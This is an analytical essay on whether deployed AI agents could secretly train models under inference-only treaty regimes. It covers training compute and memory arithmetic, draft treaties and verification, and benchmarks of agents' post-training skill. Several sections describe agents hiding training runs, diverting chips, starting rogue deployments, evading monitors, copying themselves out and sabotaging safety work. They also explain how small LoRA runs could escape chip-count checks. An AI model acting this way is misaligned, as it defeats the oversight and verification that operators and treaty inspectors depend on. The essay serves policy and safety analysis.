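# Could deployed AI agents secretly train models when only inference is allowed?

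## What is an inference-only regime, and what would count as breaking it?

An inference-only regime is a rule under which certain computers may run approved AI models but may not train any models. A treaty, a national law or a company could set such a rule. Training is any computation that changes a model's weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the model with its weights fixed, to get an answer or a piece of code. This distinction between training and inference appeals to people who want to slow AI down, because it seems to separate building stronger AI from using the AI that already exists.

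An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a code terminal, that pursues a task over many steps, sometimes for hours. The work of training a model is largely writing and launching code, which agents do routinely. If a regime stops training but leaves agents running, an agent could therefore break the rule from inside the machines it covers. How serious this risk is depends partly on exactly what the rule forbids, and defining that requires some technical detail.

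### A training step and its three phases

Suppose a developer is training a language model on a text that contains the words "The capital of France is Paris". The model receives the first five words. In the forward pass, it turns them into lists of numbers and sends these through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by its weights. The last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program already has the right token, so it can compute a loss, which measures how wrong the model was. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. It would be about 1.61 if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, and about 0.11 if the probability were 0.9.

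Next, in the backward pass, the program works through the layers from last to first and calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and the chips have to store the forward pass's intermediate results until the backward pass is finished.

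In the weight update, the program moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that the developer picks. After the update, the model gives "Paris" a probability slightly above 0.2. A real training run repeats this step many times. Each step uses a batch of millions of tokens, and thousands of chips pool their gradients.

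Inference uses only the forward pass. The model produces a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model forward again. There is no right answer to compare with, no loss and no gradient, so the weights stay the same no matter how many conversations the model has. The usual rule of thumb is that the forward pass takes two FLOP (single arithmetic operations) per weight per token, and all three phases of training together take six. So about a third of the arithmetic in training is work that an inference-only regime permits.

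Training also varies widely in scale. Pre-training builds a model from scratch and takes most of the computation. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further and can take far less. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the computation again by freezing the original weights and training a small added set. If one layer holds a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, about 67 million numbers, LoRA trains two thin grids of 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Together these hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the original. Their product has the same shape as the original grid and is added to it. The resulting model behaves differently from the approved one, so an inference-only rule would be of little use if it allowed LoRA on the grounds that the approved weights themselves hadn't changed.

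### Reinforcement learning is mostly running the model

Inference and training are harder to tell apart in reinforcement learning, which developers now use to teach models to work as agents. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as sixteen tries at fixing a bug in a program. Each recorded attempt is called a rollout. A set of software tests or a second model then scores the rollouts. If four of the sixteen fixes pass the tests, the training program adjusts the weights to make the steps taken in those four more likely and the steps in the other twelve less likely. The adjusted model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

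Generating rollouts is inference by any definition, since the weights stay fixed. Scoring them is also inference when a model does the grading. Only the weight adjustment at the end of the cycle is training in the strict sense. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on enforcing such rules, describes generating and scoring rollouts as most of what reinforcement learning involves. This is truer of chip time than of the number of operations. The adjustment takes about three times as many operations per token as generation does, but a model has to generate its attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle, and a long agent task can take hours.

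An attempt to fix a bug is the same computation whether a customer wants the fix or a trainer wants a record of the attempt for training. An inference-only rule can still restrict the training cycle if it is enforced through a list of approved models. After the first adjustment to its weights, the model is no longer the approved one, so an enforcer could object to the next round of rollouts as well as to the adjustment. The case is harder when an approved model generates the rollouts and somebody uses them to train a different model elsewhere, because the rollouts break no rule when they are generated.

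### Who wants to forbid training and keep inference

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most fully drafted proposal. It sets out a treaty, article by article, for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders expect artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond humans at every mental task) to kill everyone if anybody builds it with current methods. The treaty limits how much computation goes into models because computation can at least be counted. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably tell that before training them.

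Their reasons for leaving inference alone are partly practical. The weights of many strong models are public already. Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop people from using these models, and feasible to stop people from modifying them heavily. They also want to keep the benefits of current AI, which makes the treaty easier to sign. The limits they propose, which they call best guesses, are these:

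| Computation in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may train without asking |
| From 10²² up to the ceilings below | The state reports the run beforehand, with code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing; only listed methods are allowed |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Forbidden |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP, for any model | Forbidden |

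The ceiling for new models is a little below the roughly 3×10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. The treaty body could make exceptions for things like medical software and self-driving cars.

The draft would also require any linked group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s (an Nvidia AI chip; sixteen cost around $500,000 in 2025) to move to a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, and they expect the cap on unmonitored hardware to make an illegally large run infeasibly slow. That seems right for a new model at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take two years at the chips' full rated speed, and no real training run gets near full speed. It looks optimistic for further training of an existing model, because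 the same sixteen chips would reach the 10²³ ceiling in about ten weeks at full speed and in perhaps half a year at realistic speeds.

So the draft treaty is not strictly an inference-only regime. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion weights on ten million tokens, a reasonable amount for teaching it a new speciality, takes about 4×10¹⁸ FLOP at six FLOP per weight per token. That is less than one two-thousandth of the reporting threshold. An agent that did this unasked might break its operator's rules, but it would not break the treaty. Scher and colleagues still have inspectors of monitored chips begin by working out whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones, so enforcement depends on telling inference from training even though the treaty permits some training.

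*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a stricter but shorter ban. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read AI takeover scenario *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, written as a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good choices. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, both countries declare their computing infrastructure, and then the whole world temporarily halts all new training runs, "probably via something like inference-only verification". That description includes no exception for small runs. Training resumes after long negotiations, under a rule that the leading companies publish their algorithms and give access to their models, while the weights of the strongest models stay private.

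*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who did some of the writing for the plan, describes how it would work. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the old ones and move nearly all of them into datacentres that each side can audit. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Once training restarts, the two countries cap AI capability and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they stop again, with AI at about the level of the best human minds, and spend about ten years making AI safe.

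The two groups disagree more about the length of a halt than about training. Scher and colleagues want a halt that can last for decades, but the AI Futures Project thinks one that long would collapse. Arms treaties lapse (Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years), a cheat could use the missing 1.5 per cent of chips, and the amount of hardware needed for a dangerous model keeps shrinking. These are good reasons to plan how to use the time during a halt, but they give less support for expecting a short halt to hold, since the hidden chips are there from the first day.

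### The objection that the means stay in place

An inference-only regime leaves the chips powered and the models running, so anyone who decides to break out already has most of what they need. Scher and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild. With the chips still in place, it might move too fast for anyone to stop it. They reply that good verification, backed by a will to enforce, should be enough to prevent a rogue state from succeeding, and that governments are more likely to accept a treaty that lets them keep using AI. The point about governments is persuasive. The claim about verification is optimistic, as they more or less admit, because verification reveals that a breakout has begun but does not slow it down.

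The paper's better reply is that the halt has to come before anybody trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, or one that can do much of the work of AI research. After that, governments would need more invasive controls on inference as well as a ban on training. It was easier to assume in 2025 that a halt would come in time than it is now, when agents write so much of the AI companies' own code. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better algorithms because, by a 2024 estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after four years a fixed FLOP limit would allow models that would have needed about eighty times as much computation when the limit was set.

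Another objection concerns privacy, because checking that a datacentre does only inference requires someone to be able to look at the inference. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A would let governments tap the traffic in readable form, in an economy that by then runs on AI. Plan A's caps would reserve the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide for consumer use that nobody records, compared with up to 100 billion for use without that protection. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. Nobody could read back what an agent did in the private share of inference.

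### Two ways to cheat

Covert training is forbidden training that somebody hides from whoever enforces the rule. People tend to conflate two forms of it. In the first, an agent secretly trains something on the machines of an honest operator (the company or state that runs the datacentre). The operator then assures the verifier (the outside party that checks compliance), wrongly but in good faith, that no such training is happening. In the second, the operator itself is cheating, and the agent works for it without deceiving it. The agent may be doing exactly what its instructions ask.

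An honest operator is a great obstacle to an agent that tries to train a model secretly, because its staff can read the logs, compare weight files and shut the agent down, and they want to. A cheating operator controls the building and the logs, and agents give it labour without human witnesses. Scher and colleagues rely on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, and they are reassured that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier work. If agents did most of that work, a secret project would need far fewer of those people, and inspectors would have fewer of them to interview.

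Most writing on verification assumes that the operator is the one cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes an adversary with the resources of a state. One of its more promising ideas is to restrict the cables between groups of chips so that they can carry text but not gradients. A physical measure that works against a state should also work against an agent running in the same building, because the agent is less able to tamper with the cables than the building's owner is. But a measure that works against an agent may not work against an operator. For example, logs that would expose an agent are little use against an operator who can rewrite them.

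Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing models to refuse to help break international agreements, which would be useful in both situations. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 models with a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for later ones. An operator willing to train in secret could also train the refusal away.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* more closely addresses the case of the deceiving agent. It proposes that inspectors limit how long agents may work on their own and prevent agents from "starting training runs or authorizing new deployments".

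### Starting, hiding and assisting

An agent can start a training run without deceiving anyone. For example, an agent assigned to sort a million customer messages might fine-tune a small model because that is the cheapest way to do the job, and say so in its report. This would breach a strict inference-only rule but be legal under the treaty draft.

Hiding a training run is a separate act from starting one, and it is more relevant to the question of covert training. An agent could give a training job a misleading name or leave it out of a report, whether the job was started by the agent or by people. Evidence that agents overstep their instructions therefore does not by itself show that they would hide having done so.

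Assisting means helping with training while someone else changes the weights. The agent might write the training code, clean the data, produce or grade rollouts, or repair a crashed run. It may be unable to tell that it is assisting, because a request to solve ten thousand programming problems and save the transcripts looks the same whether the transcripts are going into a test report or a training set. A comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* defends the plan by arguing that a secret project would have a very hard time using legally deployed models for its research, because monitors would be watching the inference. That seems plausible for an agent that openly designs a new training method, but much less so for one asked to solve programming problems.

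How much of this a rule covers depends on its wording. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters by gradients "or other search/learning methods". That covers fine-tuning, LoRA and reinforcement learning, but not changing a prompt. It would also exclude the routine compression of weights to save memory, which changes their values without teaching the model anything. A verifier who works from a list of exact weights would have to add the compressed copy. On assistance, the draft counts curating and generating data among the methods used to create frontier models, so regulators at least have a term for what the agent with the programming problems is doing. Under a rule that only bans changing weights, the agent's work stays legal until somebody trains on it.

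## What would an agent need in order to train a model in secret?

An agent needs six things to train a model: chips, weights it can read, data, working training code, time, and somewhere to run the result. To train in secret, it must also use all of these without anyone noticing. Larger runs are harder to hide, and the size of a run is easy to calculate, so this section starts with chips.

### Chips

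Most deployed agents have no AI chips to train on. When a programmer uses a coding agent, the model runs on an AI company's servers, but the agent's commands run on the programmer's laptop or on a small rented machine with an ordinary processor. The agent can't make the company's chips do anything except produce its next token. The main exceptions are agents that work for machine-learning engineers, since these agents often get access to an AI chip or a whole cluster for their tasks. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes extensive internal use of the model as an autonomous agent, including in applications that use computing resources. The model has no permission to manage access controls.

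The amount of training that a chip can do follows from the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, which goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The backward pass accounts for four of the six because, as *CWM* (2025) explains in deriving the rule, it has to work out gradients for the inputs of each layer as well as for its weights. So for a model of 8 billion weights and a training text of 100 million tokens:

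6 × 8,000,000,000 × 100,000,000 = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

An H100's rated peak is 989 trillion operations a second, but training runs never reach it. Meta got between 380 and 430 trillion per chip when training its largest Llama 3 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data that used only 128 chips, reports 558 trillion per chip. Newer chips help less than their ratings suggest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports about 470 trillion for Nvidia's B300, or 21 per cent of its 2,250 trillion peak. At 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴) operations a second, the 8-billion-weight example takes 12,000 seconds, or 3.3 hours, on one chip.

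### Memory

The chips also have to hold the model. Inference needs roughly two bytes per weight, so a model of 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, plus some working space for each conversation. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into memory, shows why ordinary training needs about eight times as much. It counts these bytes for every weight:

- 2 for the weight itself
- 2 for its gradient
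- 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, because many updates are too small to register in two bytes
- 8 for two running averages, of the gradient and of its square, which the standard update method (Adam) uses to set the size of each step

That makes 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for the example, before counting the forward pass's intermediate results. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 3.3-hour run would need at least two chips, though each would be busy for only half as long. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte figure, but engineers keep lowering it. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to 7 bytes, or 5 if the program discards each gradient right after using it. At 7 bytes, the example needs 56 gigabytes and fits on one chip.

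LoRA saves more because it freezes the original weights. A frozen weight needs no gradient, precise copy or running averages, so it takes up the same two bytes as in inference. Only the added weights need all 16 bytes each. If they make up 0.4 per cent of the model, as in the earlier example of a single layer, there are about 32 million of them and they take up half a gigabyte. The total is 16.5 gigabytes instead of 128, which agrees with the nearly eightfold saving that *LoRAFusion* (2025) reports. Real savings are often smaller because the intermediate results still need space. In *SRPO* (2026), LoRA used about a third of the memory of full fine-tuning.

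LoRA also needs less computation because the program can skip the gradients for the frozen weights, which removes about two of the six FLOP. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives a consistent figure of 67 per cent of the usual computation, citing research at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

The loss in quality from using LoRA depends on what the training is for. According to the review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), LoRA does about as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, perhaps because rewards carry little information and a small set of weights can absorb it. In *SRPO*, LoRA reached 97.8 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on a mathematics competition. LoRA does worse when a model has to learn a lot from examples; the same paper cites a 13 per cent gap after large-scale training of that kind.

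A machine with enough memory to run a model has nearly enough to fine-tune it with LoRA. A rule based on the assumption that inference machines have too little memory for training would prevent full training of the models they serve, but it might not prevent LoRA fine-tuning.

### Weights that the agent can read

An agent built on a closed model such as Claude or GPT doesn't have access to its own weights. They sit in the memory of the company's servers, and the agent receives only text: its instructions, the conversation and whatever its tools return. That text doesn't include the weights, and the model can't report them if asked. Some AI companies have sold fine-tuning of closed models as a service, so an agent with a customer's account could order a training run without seeing any weights. But the company would run the training and know about it, and under an inference-only regime it would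 presumably have to close the service.

An agent with internet access and enough disk space can download open-weight models with a few billion to several hundred billion weights. If the agent itself runs on one of these models, it can train a copy of itself. If it runs on a closed model, it can still train an open one, but that will be a different and usually weaker system.

An agent inside the company that owns the closed model is the hardest case to judge. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to model weights and limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. It designed these protections against outside criminals and unsophisticated insiders. They don't cover insiders who have standing access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. An agent that maintains those systems would be in much the same position, and Anthropic acknowledges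 that it occasionally gives its model Mythos Preview relatively sensitive access.

Access to the weights and chips matters a great deal, because computation is not the main obstacle to adjusting even a very large model. Suppose a model has a trillion weights but uses only 50 billion of them for any one token, a common design. The FLOP rule counts only the weights in use, so LoRA training on 10 million tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than half as much as the 8-billion-weight example. Memory is the harder requirement to meet, since all trillion weights have to be loaded, which takes at least 25 H100s. The company already has groups of chips with the model loaded to serve customers. An outsider's agent can't get at the weights or the chips, but an internal agent might have some access to both.

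### Data, code and time

A hundred million tokens is roughly 75 million words, or 400 megabytes of text. Public collections are far larger. The final stage of training in *Deep Ignorance* alone used 50 billion tokens. An agent cut off from the internet could write its own examples, or attempt tasks and keep the attempts that pass a test. Finding good data for a particular purpose takes more skill than finding enough data.

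The code is no longer much of an obstacle. Hugging Face runs the main public library of open models, and its *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) describes instructions and scripts that let Claude pick a suitable chip, choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning, send the job to rented chips, monitor it and publish the finished model. Anthropic's listing for the same tools in Claude's coding program, *Hugging Face Skills*, shows more than 34,000 installations. How well agents do without such help is a separate question, but an agent in a normal programming environment doesn't have to invent anything to start a training run.

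Time doesn't seem to be a serious limit for small runs either. A training job can run without the agent's attention, so the agent can do its assigned work in the meantime. But the job has to finish, and the checkpoint has to reach persistent storage, before the operator reclaims the machine. Many companies delete an agent's workspace when the task ends, which would destroy an unfinished run.

### What fits inside an ordinary task

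*PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can improve models by themselves, gives an idea of a generous task budget. The agent gets an untuned model, one H100, internet access and ten hours, but no starter code or data. Ten hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second makes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, three times what the 8-billion-weight example takes. Here is how that compares with other runs, at the same rate:

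| Run | FLOP | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 8 billion weights, 10 million tokens | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 13 minutes |
| Full fine-tuning, 8 billion weights, 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 hours |
| Full fine-tuning, 70 billion weights, 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 29 hours |
| Reporting threshold in the draft treaty | 10²² | 9.5 months |
| Ceiling for new models in the draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 79 years |
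| A very large training run | 10²⁶ | 7,900 years |

Using more chips shortens a training run but doesn't reduce the total chip-hours it needs. Meta used up to 16,000 chips for its largest Llama 3 model, and the same number would take about six months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the run in *Deep Ignorance*, which was small by industry standards, took 15,632 chip-hours.

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* describes a range of possible misuse, from an agent that diverts a fine-tuning job's allowance of 100 chip-hours to one that secretly controls most of a datacentre. A hundred chip-hours is about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one seventieth of the treaty's reporting threshold. That seems a fair upper limit on what an agent could do within an ordinary task's resources, because beyond it the agent would be using chips that somebody else is waiting for.

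Even this may be too generous for an inference-only regime. In 2026, engineers give agents chips largely because the engineers' job is to train models. If training were illegal, nobody would give agents chips for it, and an agent would have to divert them from serving customers or from permitted research.

Small runs can still change a model a great deal. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that the untuned models average 7.5 per cent on the seven tests in *PostTrainBench*, while the versions that Claude Opus 4.8 trained average 32.9 per cent. *RSI-Prime* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-weight model trained by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53.7 per cent on a newer version of the benchmark. Some of this improvement is probably easy to achieve, because an untuned model has only learned to continue text and can fail a test by not answering in the expected form. The 4-billion-weight model also remains far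 weaker than the agent that trained it.

A run of this size could make a model better at one kind of task, stop it from refusing dangerous requests, or give it a behaviour that its developers didn't intend. It couldn't produce a strong model from scratch. It is also unlikely to make a frontier model much better in general, since the developer has already done far more of the same kinds of training.

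### A checkpoint that nothing may run

A training run produces a file of new weights but doesn't change the weights of the agent that launched it, so that agent becomes no more capable. For the run to count as self-improvement, the new model has to be used. Scher and Thiergart discuss restricting chips so that they run only models that an international authority has approved. If every chip had this restriction and it worked, a secret checkpoint would be useless until the rule lapsed or somebody bypassed the restriction on a chip.

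Without universal locks, the value of a checkpoint depends on its size, and this mostly favours the enforcer. A model with 8 billion weights shrinks to about 4 gigabytes after routine compression and runs on a good laptop, which no treaty is likely to cover. But such a model can do little that freely available ones can't. A secretly improved model with a trillion weights could be worth a lot. Although training can take only an afternoon, running that model would tie up dozens of AI chips for as long as anyone used it.

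People may notice that. Anthropic says that chips suitable for inference are extremely valuable and that many of its staff could spot and investigate unwanted use, but it rates this as only a weak safeguard against a rogue deployment (a copy of a model that runs without the normal safety measures). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment, but couldn't hide one of significant scale from a company that was actively investigating. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so its conclusion that agents couldn't hide a significant one may already be out of date.

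LoRA is an exception because its added weights might take up only tens of megabytes and can share a copy of the original model that is already running. A LoRA-trained version of an approved model therefore needs hardly any chips of its own, so counting chips won't reveal it. An enforcer would have to know what the servers compute, which makes a list of approved weights harder to enforce than it sounds.

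A checkpoint can also be useful to someone who never deploys it. A researcher, human or AI, might train a small model to find out whether a new method works, test it briefly and delete it, keeping only a conclusion that fits in a paragraph.

For an agent deceiving an honest operator, the hardest requirement is therefore finding somewhere to run the trained model, at least if the model is large. A cheating operator can assign chips to it and only has to hide this from the verifier.

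### Agents as insiders

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, treats unauthorised training as a danger in its own right. It focuses on the point when agents do most of an AI company's research and engineering, defined as when the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers.

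At that stage, they argue, an agent with its own goals could sabotage safety work to conceal them, or set up an unauthorised internal deployment on chips meant for experiments. It might also compromise the servers, so that staff no longer knew what code was running. Their first example of egregious misuse of computing power is an agent starting an unauthorised training run, and they want companies to have tools that would detect it.

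Yet when Clymer and colleagues describe what an agent would do with diverted chips, nearly all their examples are research: how to get past monitors, how to copy itself to other machines, how to find unknown flaws in software. An existing model can do that work with its weights fixed. An agent with ten spare chips would usually get more from running a strong model, if it could reach one, than from training a weak one. A rule against training therefore wouldn't cover much of what Clymer and colleagues worry about.

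Training matters more in the paper's account of rapid improvement. Agents might discover better algorithms and use them to discover still better ones. Or a model might generate training data, learn from it, and then generate better data. A model that had copied itself out of the company could continue this process elsewhere and become dangerous only after months or years. The paper describes these hypotheses as speculative and highly uncertain.

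Their definition of rapid improvement requires agents to reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and "little compute", which they define as less than 100 times what the leading developers use for training. If a leading run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, that allows up to 10²⁸ FLOP, or 790,000 chip-years at the rate used above. A company or a state might be able to use that much compute, but no agent could hide it inside another task.

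To build a model of that class from scratch within 100 chip-hours, an agent would need training methods about 700,000 times as efficient. The draft treaty relies on an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the gain would take about twelve years, though agents that were good at research could shorten the wait considerably. An agent that started from a stolen frontier model wouldn't have to wait at all, since it would need only enough computation to improve that model.

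## Can today's agents do the training work on their own?

An agent with 100 chip-hours can start a training run, but its skill determines whether the run produces anything useful. Running a published recipe, such as fine-tuning a model on a collection of solved programming problems, takes the least skill. Improving a recipe by trying variations and keeping whatever raises a score takes more. Inventing a method takes the most. One example is Muon, a way of calculating weight updates that came out of original research in October 2024. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Muon cut a standard small training job from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

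Most covert training by a deployed agent would need only published methods, which already cover the kinds of change a small training run can make. Agents would need to invent new methods mainly in the more alarming scenarios, where they build a strong model with far less computation than its developers would use.

### Running a known recipe

In one run of *PostTrainBench*, the test that gives an agent ten hours on one H100, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, better at writing short Python functions. It searched the web for data, wrote a LoRA training script and added a filter to keep the test's problems out of the training set. Its first training run used 203,178 examples and hit a time limit after nearly six hours, with 38 per cent of the work done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, tracked down a missing configuration file and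 had time left for one more round. The model's score rose from 0 to 37.3 per cent. Running the agent cost $4.62, plus the rent of the chip.

A careful engineer would have estimated the length of that first run before giving it most of the day. Still, the agent recovered without help, and agents have improved quickly since. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent across four small models and seven tests. The human baseline, the official versions tuned by the models' own developers, averaged 51.1 per cent. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the untuned models' average from 7.5 to 18.1 per cent, which is about two thirds of the best agent's gain, without any training.

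That is no longer true. The 32.9 per cent that Claude Opus 4.8 later achieved covers 58 per cent of the distance from the untuned models to the official ones, against 36 per cent for Opus 4.6. *TrainExplorer* also gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the four models, Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Untuned | Tuned by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 0.0 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
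| School mathematics | 21.1 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Programming | 6.1 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 4.9 | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Health advice | 0.0 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Competition mathematics | – | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing | 0.4 | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 4.5 | 36.5 | 44.8 |

The comparison somewhat favors the agent, because Sol tuned a separate copy of the model for each test, while the official version is a single model that has to handle every task. This hardly matters for covert training, since someone who tunes a model in secret probably wants it for one purpose.

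An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20 per cent in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7 per cent in an open-source one. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several newer scaffolds that raise scores by organising the search for data or laying out the work as explicit steps. The paper's own project produces practice tasks in bulk so that researchers can train the skill of tuning models into an agent's weights. Scores on this kind of work will probably keep rising.

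Some evidence also comes from inside OpenAI, which announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model from a fairly vague prompt and said that this saved researchers several weeks (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page safety document for the models doesn't mention Sol's contribution. If the announcement is accurate, agents can already run a tuning recipe on a commercial product when they have access to a company's systems.

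Three older tests are now mostly of historical interest. MLE-bench (2024) entered agents in 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The best agent at first won medals in 17 per cent of the contests, and by early 2026 the leading entries on the public leaderboard won them in more than 60 per cent. RE-Bench (2024), from METR, compared agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems. The agents did better when both had two hours and slightly worse when both had eight. METR also estimates the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That estimate grew from about 40 minutes in 2024 to about 12 hours in early 2026, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). PaperBench (2025) had agents reproduce the results of machine-learning papers from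 scratch, and the best one earned 21 per cent of the marks. Agents have become much better engineers since then, but an experiment by Epoch AI, described below, suggests that they still can't be relied on to reproduce a paper.

### Improving a recipe

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a more open job. The agents had to find a training method that made a small model (roughly 2 to 7 billion weights) less deceptive, less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes, or less prone to one of eight other failures.

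Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read about earlier methods, write a short paper on its own idea, and train the model for about half an hour on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public tests, and the agents shared their scores and code. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before each run.

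The best methods partly reduced all ten failures, and the improvement held up on a further test that the agents never saw. For the habit of agreeing with the user, the full set-up closed 23 per cent of the gap to a perfect score in one comparison and 29 per cent in another.

For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Chen and colleagues say that it isn't a direct comparison. I think the result shows only that easy trial and error can make up for a lot of expertise when a program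 can score each trial, not that agents have better ideas than researchers.

The search was also small enough that an agent might be able to run it on diverted compute. Its 150 half-hour runs come to 75 chip-hours, and an agent might divert about 100 from an ordinary task. The agents also needed little from outside. Cutting off their internet access made no detectable difference in the one run that tested it, and 74 per cent of the methods took training data from the small model's own outputs. The procedure doesn't depend on the goal being a good one, so an agent could presumably run the same search for a behaviour that its operator didn't want.

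Other researchers have measured whether agents can make training faster. The usual test is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, 18 models working as agents made 153 attempts at a version that counts training steps. The model they trained had only 124 million weights. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs, no internet access and a starting recipe that took 3,290 steps, compared with a human record of 2,600. To claim an improvement, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed starting points and beat the target on average.

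Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, which closed 82 per cent of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 36 per cent. These are each model's best runs, and they partly reflect luck, since two attempts by the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day.

Almost all the models found similar ideas, but the best ones ran better experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or mistook a crash in their own code for a failure of the idea. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retried failed ideas when the recipe changed. Fable 5 found that some pairs of changes improved results together even though each made them worse alone. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether this was because of the contest or the models.

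Results on similar tests vary widely. Prime Intellect cites a test by the company Intology in which agents given 2.7 days recovered less than 10 per cent of five months of human progress. The choice of model may explain much of the difference, since GPT-5.5 closed only 8 per cent of the gap in Prime Intellect's own runs. By contrast, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an automated search that cut a nanoGPT run from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the search tended to stop finding better ideas early. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 also set the best result in a contest to train an image classifier on a single chip.

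### Inventing a method

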